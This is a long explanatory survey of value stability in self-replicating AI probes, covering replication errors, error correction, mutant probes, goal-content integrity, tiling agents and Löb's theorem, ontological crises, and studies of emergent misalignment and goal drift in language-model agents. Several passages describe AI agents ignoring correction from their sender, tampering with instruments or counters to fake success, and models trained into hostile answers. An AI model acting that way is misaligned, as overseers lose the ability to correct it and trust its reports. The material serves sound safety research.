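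Kowald took the idea from cell biology. Cells make proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, which contain proteins that earlier ribosomes made. A slightly faulty ribosome therefore makes slightly faulty parts for the next one. If accuracy is below a critical level, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this an *error catastrophe*. Above that level, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilizes.

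Kowald's model for probes is deliberately simple. The quality $S$ of a probe in generation $n$, and the time $T$ it takes to build a successor, are

$$S(n) = q^n, \qquad T(n) = \frac{k}{S(n) - S_d}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of quality that each generation keeps, $S_d$ is the quality below which a probe can no longer reproduce, and $k$ sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its quality ($q = 0.95$) and sets $S_d$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 425, so that building the first successor takes 500 years. Quality falls below the critical level after 45 generations. Replication slows down long before that, and by generation 44 it takes about 90,000 years. If stars are 5 light years apart and each trip takes 500 years, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light years, a distance that perfect probes would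 have covered in 45,000 years.

Kowald stresses that this happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. A copy with a flawless record of its values could still settle only a small bubble of stars in a new galaxy. If it stayed in one place and rebuilt its machines every 500 years, it would go through two million generations in a billion years. It would stay above Kowald's critical level for that long only if each generation lost no more than about one part in a million of its quality. The decline could eventually damage the record too, because worse factories would make worse components, and error correction works only while components fail less often than some threshold.

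The model doesn't show that any of this must happen, because it assumes that a fixed share of quality is lost in every generation. That assumption leads to collapse for every $q$ below 1, yet cells avoid it. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that reproduces indefinitely, but he argues on economic grounds that nobody would want to. Living beings have finite resources and lifespans, and he puts the lifespans at a few millennia at most. They would want results from nearby stars soon, and checking every part to a high standard makes a probe larger and slower to reproduce. So they would choose a fast design that eventually wears out but lasts enough generations for their purposes.

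This premise doesn't fit the fleet's sender, who is planning for billions of years and would have strong reason to spend the extra resources on the more accurate machine.

### Codes, calibration and the missing few percent

Ellery and Eiben were designing self-replicating machines for the Moon and wanted to stop them from evolving. They propose storing perhaps five copies of the construction program, like the five computers of the Space Shuttle, and adding several layers of error-correcting code. Each layer lowers the error rate but takes more memory. They base their target of one error in $10^{15}$ bits on a population of a million machines. The error rate for copying human DNA is about one in $10^8$.

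That target suits a short program but not a large mind, because each copy of a petabyte at this error rate would still introduce about eight wrong bits. Ellery and Eiben say that the required rate depends on the length of the program, and stronger codes could meet a stricter rate. They also admit that their method may only slow evolution, because some copying errors will get through if the population keeps growing.

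Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, explains that codes are the only one of these earlier safeguards that would work for interstellar probes. Another safeguard, cutting off rare materials supplied from a central depot, is impossible over interstellar distances. He also proposes a generation counter modelled on the caps of human chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides. A machine would physically remove one memory cell from the counter before each replication and stop when none remained. With two offspring per machine in each generation, 24 generations would be enough to produce hundreds of billions of machines. This limit gives errors fewer generations to accumulate, but a faulty counter could lead to runaway growth, much as cancer cells rebuild their chromosome caps and keep dividing.

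Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes remove the error catastrophe. Codes alone can't do this, because the decline Kowald describes can happen even when the data contains no errors. Ellery's other proposal, precise measurement and calibration, answers Kowald's objection. The record can give the size of each part as a number, in units based on the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same in every galaxy. A worn lathe can then still produce good parts if the factory measures each one against this standard and rejects those that are off, so the faults of one generation need not carry over to the next.

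Building such a factory from raw rock may be the harder problem. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, notes that a classic NASA study assumed a system could make 90–96% of its own parts and get the rest from home. The rest includes the parts that are hardest to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Even a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, which has to be made in a furnace. Marinko adds that nobody has data on how machines age over more than about 50 years. A probe might have to arrive in working order after tens of thousands of years, and ships bound for other galaxies would travel for billions.

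Marinko doesn't claim that physics rules such probes out, and he asks for detailed plans that would prove him wrong. Ellery is more optimistic, but by 2022 his group had 3D-printed electric motors but no active computing device. These doubts matter for values because a copy that cannot make new memory chips cannot keep replacing the replicas of its record, and no code can then preserve that record. A sender could launch a much larger ship with more of the industry already on board, but could not supply spare parts afterwards.

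### When faulty copies outbreed the rest

The errors discussed so far harm only the copy that suffers them. If machines reproduce, errors can also spread, some faster than others. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) compares this to cancer: a mutated probe might no longer have the goals of a healthy one and could fill the galaxy with its descendants. If one machine in 10,000 has a fault that makes it produce 1% more offspring per generation, its line will outnumber all the others after about 930 generations, whatever the fault has done to its values.

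Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Things must multiply, their offspring must resemble them, and the resemblance must be imperfect, so that new variants arise and can be inherited. A robot whose arm is broken by a cosmic ray doesn't pass the damage on to the robots it builds, but it does pass on a wrong bit in the program it builds them from. Freitas and Merkle also relay Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a defective lever arm might cause the same defect in every arm made with its help, even though the blueprint is correct. He compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Selection could act on such defects even if every code worked perfectly, which is another reason to measure parts against an outside standard.

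Selection can start very soon. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes computer models in which hand-designed programs copied one another with a small chance of mutation. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and had an advantage because they took less time to copy, and the original programs became shorter too. A space probe might gain in the same way by dropping its error correction. With five replicas at each of five sites, 24 of every 25 bits are redundant, and a mutant that kept only one replica would have more room for everything else. It would also mutate faster. The saving would be small, however, if only the record of values and a few other vital files were stored with this much redundancy.

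Several studies of alien probes ask what would happen if mutants began to treat the originals as raw material. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits. In its simulations the populations either rose and fell in cycles or settled at fixed levels, and large numbers of the original probes could survive. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that this model makes the mutants depend on the originals for food, like foxes. Mutant probes could still mine asteroids. With $x$ originals and $y$ mutants, Chen and his co-authors write

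$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy - Bx, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y + Ay + Bx.$$

The originals multiply at rate $\alpha$, turn into mutants at rate $B$ and are eaten by mutants at a rate set by $\beta$. The mutants gain from eating originals ($\delta$) and from raw materials ($A$), and die at rate $\gamma$. If $A$ is greater than $\gamma$, the mutants keep multiplying even with no originals to eat. Once the number of mutants, $y$, passes $(\alpha - B)/\beta$, the originals decline towards extinction. The total number of probes still grows exponentially, but they are all mutants. The same happens if $B$ is zero, so a single mutation at the start is enough.

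These equations describe probes that can all reach one another. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that mutants start later than the originals and travel no faster, so in infinite space they could never overtake the outer edge of the expansion. Inside a single galaxy, the originals would run out of room and the mutants could catch up, but they could never catch up with originals in a separated galaxy. If mutants took over copy 700's galaxy, copy 12's galaxy would be safe, but copy 700 could not call for help.

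Chen and his co-authors advise against programming a probe to shut down if it has mutated so far that it no longer recognises the originals as its own kind. Doing so would link recognition to feeding, so one mutation might affect both and could produce a mutant that ate only originals, which would stop the exponential growth. This advice makes sense for someone who wants as many probes as possible, even if they are mutants, but the sender of the fleet would strongly object to mutants.

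Freitas and Merkle describe a check that suits the sender better. A *checksum* is a short number computed from a long record, and nearly any change to the record changes it. Before building anything, a machine computes the checksum of its program and halts if the result is wrong. A random change would get past a 64-bit checksum about once in 18 billion billion times. A mutation could also disable the check, so a careful designer would have several machines test each new program before any of them built from it. If few enough errors go undetected, selection has no variation to act on, because every generation starts from the same record.

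These methods protect the record only against accidents. Codes cannot catch changes that come from correct processing, such as learning. They also cannot stop a copy from deliberately changing its values, because it can rewrite its own record, reset all the replicas to match and compute a new checksum.

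## Why an agent would protect its own goals

A copy would deliberately change its values only if it wanted to, and according to a well-known argument, almost any capable agent would not. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) describes several "drives" that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract them, including a drive to preserve its goals. Bostrom (2012) makes a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses the name *goal-content integrity* for an agent's instrumental reason to prevent changes to its *final goals*, which are the things it wants for their own sake. The reason is *instrumental* because preventing those changes helps the agent with something else.

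Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to. An agent could likewise protect its goals because it had worked out that doing so was useful.

The argument has two premises. The agent judges possible futures by the goals it has now, and a later self with different goals would do less for those present goals. It follows that the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Suppose copy 12 could replace its concern for living planets with a desire for as much metal as possible. Its later self would be delighted with the metal. But copy 12 has to choose now, while it still cares about living planets, and by that standard the result would be terrible. If $u$ stands for its present values and $v$ for the new ones, it keeps $u$ because

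$$E[u \mid \text{later self pursues } u] > E[u \mid \text{later self pursues } v],$$

where $E$ is the expected value. Both sides measure success by $u$. Bostrom points out that the argument covers only final goals, since an agent will routinely change its plans and subgoals as it learns more.

### Judging the future by present goals

Some agents don't judge the future by their present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies a model in which an agent can change its goals at any time without penalty. A *utility function* scores how good each outcome is, here from 0 to 1 at each step. Each step counts for less than the one before by a factor $\gamma$, so a future that scores $s$ at every step is worth $s/(1-\gamma)$ in total.

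Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program whose goal is to win at chess, which finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a perfect score. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that, by its original goal, the program would average 0.6 per step if it kept trying to win and 0.1 if it stopped. They distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the two options as follows.

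| Kind of agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later self to | Keeping the goal | Changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Be satisfied with anything | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Play as before, whatever it changes | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Act on whatever goals it then has | 60 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its goal or damage its own circuits by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will serve its original goal as well as the first would have. This holds even if the agent breaks ties at random. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches, so the agent might adopt a policy that would perform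 badly in situations it knows it will never face.

A realistic agent may still tamper with its evidence. The chess program would keep its goal of winning, but if that goal depends on what the display shows, it might alter the display. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing. Similarly, a copy whose goal was "my instruments report no dying planets" could break its instruments and keep that goal unchanged for a billion years.

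The argument also assumes that the agent has a consistent ranking to judge by. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles forever, each time to a city they like better than the last. He argues that self-improving agents will remove such inconsistencies if doing so doesn't take too many resources, partly because rivals could exploit them. Bostrom is less sure. He says that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker has little to lose by keeping some inconsistent beliefs. A separated copy might have no rivals. It could still waste resources by going in circles, but it would have less reason to remove inconsistencies that do it no harm.

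### When a different goal would serve the old one better

Omohundro and Bostrom describe cases in which an agent would better achieve its present goals by changing them. Several of these depend on how others react. In an example that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent makes itself value revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and shows this to its rivals so that they won't attack. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.

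An agent might also change its goals under pressure. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) mentions a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that prefers a partial change of goals to destruction. If destruction would preserve none of what an agent hoped to achieve and the change would preserve 30% of it, the agent should accept the change.

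Other exceptions involve goals about the agent's own goals. Omohundro imagines a utility function that measures how long the agent's stored utility function is zero. The agent would score best by replacing the stored function, although he doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. Bostrom gives a less strange example, an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. He thinks something similar may happen when people decide to have a child. They may not care much for children at the time, but they expect to love their own and may want to become someone who does. He also suggests that people let their values drift, often because they don't know exactly what those values are.

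Finally, an agent may delete part of its goals to save storage or computing time. Suppose copy 12 finds no sign of life in its galaxy and considers deleting the rule about living planets. If storing the rule loses one unit of value but has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million, it saves ten units on average, so the copy should keep the rule.

Separation removes most of these exceptions. Copies can't threaten, pay or make deals with each other, so only agents in the same galaxy, such as aliens, could give a copy a reason to change its goals for the sake of a bargain. But separation makes the storage exception stronger. Copy 12 can never affect copy 700's galaxy, so the part of copy 12's values that ranks events there no longer seems to affect what it does. Deleting that part would leave it with different values from copy 700. A sender can avoid this by writing general rules. "Spare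 living planets" takes no more storage than "spare living planets in this galaxy", so a copy would save nothing by narrowing the rule.

Bostrom mentions one reason for an agent to change its goals that would still apply if its copies could never communicate again. An agent might treat its own choices as evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere. It might then adopt a goal of helping those agents, because this would be evidence that they had adopted the same goal. He adds that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

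### Protecting the goals of distant copies

Suppose copy 12 wants living planets left alone everywhere, and copy 700 can affect as many planets as it can. From copy 12's point of view, it would be just as bad for copy 700 to lose this value as to lose it itself, so it has the same reason to protect copy 700's goals as its own. It would have no such reason if its goal were its own happiness. An agent that cared only about the present moment would not even have a reason to protect its own future goals.

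Bostrom considers goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged, more fundamental than survival for software agents. People usually value survival for its own sake, but a program that can make exact duplicates of itself may not care which of them keeps running. He suggests that it might make more sense to tell such programs apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A copy with impartial goals might therefore let itself be destroyed if this kept two other copies' goals from changing.

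Copies like this would agree before launch to put safeguards on every ship. Suppose a safeguard reduces what a ship can achieve by 2%, but lowers the chance of its copy's values changing from 10% to 1%. If a copy with changed values achieves nothing worthwhile, the safeguard raises each ship's expected achievement from 90% to about 97% of the maximum. Copy 12 should want a safeguard on copy 700's ship as much as on its own. After separation, copy 12 still has a reason to care about copy 700's goals but can protect only its own.

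The argument for goal-content integrity gives a copy a reason to keep whatever values it has, even if they aren't the ones it had at launch. If an accident turns copy 700 into a metal-lover, it will judge the future by how much metal it expects, so it will have a reason to keep its new goal. It might even improve its error correction so that nothing could restore the old one.

### Wanting to keep goals and being able to

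A realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model knows exactly what each change to itself would do, but real agents may not. Omohundro points out that designers may leave an agent's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Such an agent could change its goals by accident while trying to make the algorithm faster. He therefore expects agents to study themselves carefully and state their goals explicitly before they change anything, but even an agent that does this cannot resist drift it doesn't notice.

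A sender might try to prevent harmful changes by blocking a copy's access to its own code or giving it an aversion to modifying itself. Omohundro thinks this would fail if the changes served the agent's goals, since the agent could build other machines to do what it could not do itself. Such a barrier might still prevent accidents, and a copy that wanted to keep its goals would have no reason to get around it.

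Goal-content integrity may also hinder changes the sender wants. If the sender finds a mistake in the goals after launch and sends a correction, a copy that judges the correction by its current goals has a reason to ignore it. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents. The sender could try to write "accept corrections from home" into the goals before launch, but the copy would then have to distinguish real corrections from forged or damaged ones.

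Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that are supposed to learn their values from experience. If learning changes the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection* that a designer can't avoid this by giving the agent no initial values, because it would then have no motivation to do anything, including learning. If an agent has to learn its values while it works, the values it already has can influence what it learns.

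### Trusting a successor

A copy that works for billions of years will probably build better versions of itself. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes an agent as *tiling* itself when it creates similar or slightly better agents, which do the same in turn. The word comes from floor tiles that repeat the same pattern. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time.

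An agent cannot predict everything a cleverer successor will do. If a chess player could predict every move of a stronger player, the two would be equally strong. The agent must therefore be able to trust its successor without knowing in advance what it will choose, a requirement that Demski and colleagues, following Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, call the *Vingean Principle*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, says that each agent has all the power in one sense, the first because it decides what to build and the successor because it is much more intelligent.

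Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only if they can prove from a fixed list of axioms that it is safe. They found that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb creates an obstacle when such an agent tries to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

1. The agent knows that its successor will act only if it has a proof that the action is safe.
2. It can't go through all of its successor's future proofs in advance, so it must show in general that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe.
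3. For each possible action, it must therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe."
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever the axioms prove "if there is a proof of $S$, then $S$", they also prove $S$ itself.
5. If the agent could prove the general claim, it could therefore prove that every action was safe, including mining a living planet. Its proofs would be worthless.

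So if the axioms are sound, the agent cannot prove that its successor will act safely. In symbols, with $\Box S$ for "there is a proof of $S$" and $\vdash$ for "the axioms prove", Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } \vdash \Box S \to S, \text{ then } \vdash S.$$

This is surprising because "if there is a proof of $S$, then $S$" seems too modest a claim to establish $S$. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that means "if there is a proof of $L$, then $S$." Suppose there is a proof of $L$. Anyone can check that proof, so there is also a proof that $L$ has a proof. Combining this with what $L$ means gives a proof of $S$, so by assumption $S$ is true. We have shown that if there is a proof of $L$, then $S$ is true, which is exactly what $L$ means. This proves $L$, and since $L$ now has a proof, $S$ follows.

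The obstacle applies even if the successor is identical to the agent, because the agent would still have to show that its own axioms prove only true things. It can approve a successor with weaker axioms if its own are strong enough to show that the weaker ones are reliable. But that successor must then give its own successor even weaker axioms, so a copy that rebuilt itself two million times would have to weaken its axioms two million times. A sender could in principle supply enough axioms for a fixed number of generations, but each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

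Demski and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities, which offers a possible solution. An agent that maximizes expected value can build a successor if the result is likely enough to be good, without proof that the successor will always be right.

For an agent's values to last over many generations, each rebuilding must be very unlikely to change them. If each rebuilding has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a successor with the wrong values, the chance that two million rebuildings all go well is about 14%. To raise this to 99%, the risk per rebuilding would have to be about one in 200 million.

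A little uncertainty doesn't solve every problem that Löb's theorem causes, either. In a puzzle from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to, and may find a proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes "if I take the $10, I get nothing" true in the logician's sense, because any "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false. If the agent were only 95% sure that it was facing this choice, the same faulty reasoning could still apply to the case it considered 95% likely.

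### What *Understanding Trust* proves

Armstrong did not prove tiling for any probabilistic agent. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of it for versions of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have committed to before making its observations. In their setting, an agent responds to each observation with an action, and some actions rewrite its response to other observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same but rewrites nothing. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

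Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which picks a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected value depends only on the behaviour it produces, not on whether the agent modified itself to produce it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it and has the same expected value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen every response doesn't need to trust its later self to choose well.

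UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it has to rely on choices it hasn't yet worked out. This can go wrong, as it did for the agent that pressed the red button twice because it expected to press red on the other try. Demski and colleagues first rule out such traps by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good as the agent's. They admit this comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

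Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its later choices. If $o$ is what the agent observes, $\pi(o)$ its response, $a_m$ any self-modifying action, $A_{-m}$ the set of ordinary actions and $u$ the agent's utility, then

$$E(u \mid \pi(o)=a_m) \le \max_{a \in A_{-m}} E(u \mid \pi(o)=a).$$

In words, no self-modifying action looks better to the agent than its best ordinary action. The theorem has five assumptions:

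- A self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot trigger further modifications.
- It is worth the same as its harmless lookalike would be if the agent were going to give the new response anyway.
- The agent expects its best later choice to be as valuable as it really is, even before it knows what that choice will be.
- The best response to one observation stays the best when the agent also takes into account its best response to the other.
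- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0.

Suppose copy 12 considers rewriting itself so that it will always fly past a certain kind of planet. Rewriting itself is worth the same as pretending to do so and later choosing to fly past. But the copy expects its later self to pick the best response, which is at least as good as flying past. So it gains nothing by fixing the response now.

The theorem can also apply to different copies. Demski and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of what it observes, so "I am copy 700 and I see a living planet" is an observation. Rewriting copy 700 before launch is therefore the same kind of action as an agent rewriting its own later response. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the sender has no reason to rewrite the copy. The assumptions did not hold for the ships carrying the forest and the reef, because each copy's best choice depended on what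 the others would do.

Under the first assumption, the theorem covers only changes to an agent's response to a single observation. This excludes the change that matters most here, replacing a copy's values, which would alter its responses to countless observations. Demski and colleagues expect that future work can relax this assumption considerably, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences. Demski and colleagues also assume that self-modifications always work as intended and that the hardware runs the program correctly.

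Demski and colleagues also consider the assumption about the value of later choices rather strong, comparing it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. An agent with limited computing power has a further problem. Its beliefs may be almost arbitrary until it has had time to think, yet under UDT it must act on commitments it would have made at that stage. Demski and colleagues outline how a better theory might handle this, but they have not yet proved a tiling theorem for such agents.

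*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their work, weakens the assumption about later choices. If the agent can underestimate the value of those choices by up to $\varepsilon$, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. Under several further assumptions, the average size of this apparent advantage shrinks to zero over time for an agent that keeps learning.

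An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if it never stops making mistakes. If it made one decision a year and went wrong in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make only 30 mistakes in a billion years, but a single one could change its values permanently. The follow-up also includes a version with fewer assumptions about how the agent's choices affect one another, but there the agent must keep exploring, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. Everitt and colleagues point out that exploring usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring.

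## How values can change when no data is corrupted

A copy that wants to keep its values and stores every bit correctly may still end up with different values, because it has to learn. Forethought notes that error correction doesn't prevent this, because the change comes from programs that are running correctly. A copy that settles a galaxy must learn about its planets, develop rules of thumb and revise its concepts, all of which change its memory. A checksum can detect that a file has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

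People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. A designer could build a copy free of the first three, but it would still have to learn, and what it learned could change its values.

### Learning that changes values along with beliefs

As Forethought describes them, human values seem to be spread over many rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought. If artificial minds are similar, a new experience might occasionally shift their values as well as their beliefs. In a neural network, for example, the same numbers, called weights, contribute to many different abilities, so training that improves one ability can alter others. Learning would be safe if a copy kept its values in a separate file, such as a table that scored every outcome, and updated only its beliefs.

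In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards, it gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. These answers included a statement that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues think the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

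Betley and colleagues also trained two versions of a second model, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and compared them every ten steps. After about 40 steps, the versions began to differ in their tendency to give bad answers. If copy 12 had trained on the secure code and copy 700 on the insecure code, both would have carried out their training correctly and still ended up with different values. But the researchers deliberately chose bad examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary experience would change a copy.

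Ellery and Eiben propose keeping the weights of their machines' neural networks fixed, but a copy can also learn by writing things down. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. They let it work through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and write down strategies it had learned. With these notes available, it refused only 54.4% of the harmful requests, although its weights had not changed. In another test, an agent with a record of past successes as a medical assistant told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

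Agents with the same weights can come to behave differently because of their memories. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), agents that shared one language model and began with no personality or memories came to behave differently as they moved around and received different messages. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the memories of two agents in a simulated society, and the transplanted memories affected each agent's later behavior.

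*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) contains a small numerical model of the same process. Five identical agents can each be calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. Each has its own random experiences, and when its current disposition suits an experience, that disposition becomes more likely to return. After 600 steps, the five agents had settled on an average of 2.8 different dispositions. Agents that had similar random experiences but never updated themselves didn't settle on any. The designers built this feedback into the model, so it illustrates how copies could diverge but doesn't show that they would.

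Not learning also had a drawback in the same model. When the researchers made each agent's favourite disposition unsuitable, all 150 learning agents across 30 runs switched to another, but the agents that never updated themselves couldn't adapt.

### When a goal's concepts are replaced

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. If the agent replaces its model, the words in its goals may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and in its new model atoms are not basic objects and might not appear at all. It has to work out what its goal now means before it can plan anything.

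The goal of sparing living planets could run into the same problem. Suppose copy 700 develops a better theory of chemistry that replaces the line between living and lifeless matter with a scale of how well a chemical system maintains itself. The copy must then decide where on this scale "living" begins, and copy 12, which has met different borderline cases, may choose another point.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal from an old model to a new one. For every state $s$ in the new model, the agent estimates the probability $\phi(r \mid s)$ that it corresponds to state $r$ in the old model. If $U_0$ is the old utility function, the new one is

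$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\,U_0(r).$$

The difficulty is finding $\phi$. De Blanc looks for two translations, $\phi$ from new to old and $\psi$ from old to new, that let each model imitate the other. An agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as if it had used the new model throughout. The same should work in the opposite direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ stand for the old and new models' predictions about action $x$, $A_0$ and $A_1$ for their predictions about observations, and $D(P\|Q)$ for how badly $Q$ approximates $P$. The program then looks for the translations that minimize

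$$\sum_x \left[D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)\right] + D(A_1\|A_0\phi) + D(A_0\|A_1\psi).$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation his program found. The last column gives the result for a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

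| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Worth if the goal was the right-hand end | Worth if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been to stand in the second cell, it would now assign half the full value to the middle cell, which didn't exist in its old model.

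The translation is least accurate in the middle. If the agent starts in cell 3 and moves right, it will be in cell 4. But if it predicts the result by translating into the old model and back, it gives cell 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% for cell 5 and 14% for cell 3.

De Blanc's program started its search from random values and sometimes got stuck on inferior translations, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. Two copies starting from different random values could therefore adopt different translations, and so different goals. Giving both copies the same random numbers would prevent this only if they also replaced the same old model with the same new one. Copies in different galaxies might make discoveries in a different order, and de Blanc's method doesn't guarantee that two small translations give the same result as one large one.

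De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, works only for models with a limited number of states, and takes too much computing for large ones. An agent could avoid the problem if its goals were defined only in terms of its sensor readings, because its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people who build agents care about the world, not sensor readings. The copy that broke its instruments so they would show no dying planets had a goal defined by its readings.

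### Arguments in a different order

Two copies could read exactly the same arguments and still reach different conclusions because they read them in a different order. This would not happen to an ideal reasoner who was only learning facts. By the rules of probability, the result of learning $a$ and then $b$ about a hypothesis $h$ is the same as that of learning $b$ and then $a$:

$$P(h)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(b \mid h, a) = P(h)\,P(b \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, b).$$

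But an agent may not treat moral arguments this way. Suppose a copy accepts any convincing principle that doesn't contradict one it has already accepted. Copy 12 first reads an argument that a planet is living only if something on it is reproducing. Copy 700 first reads an argument that a planet is living if anything on it could ever be revived. Each later reads the other argument and rejects it. When each finds a frozen planet with dormant spores, copy 12 mines its planet and copy 700 leaves its planet alone. Neither has made an error by its own standards, and each could have reached the other's conclusion if it had read the arguments in the opposite order.

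### Measuring drift in language models

Several groups have measured whether agents based on language models keep to a goal. These agents get their goal from a *system prompt*, standing instructions at the start of the text they work from. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one of two goals, either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but none contained an order to switch.

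Arike and colleagues compared each agent with the same model under no pressure and ran every test with 20 sets of random choices. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. Under a plain prompt, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell considerably when the prompt added that the agent had no other goal.

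In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit before switching to its real goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still behaved almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell stocks it should no longer have held.

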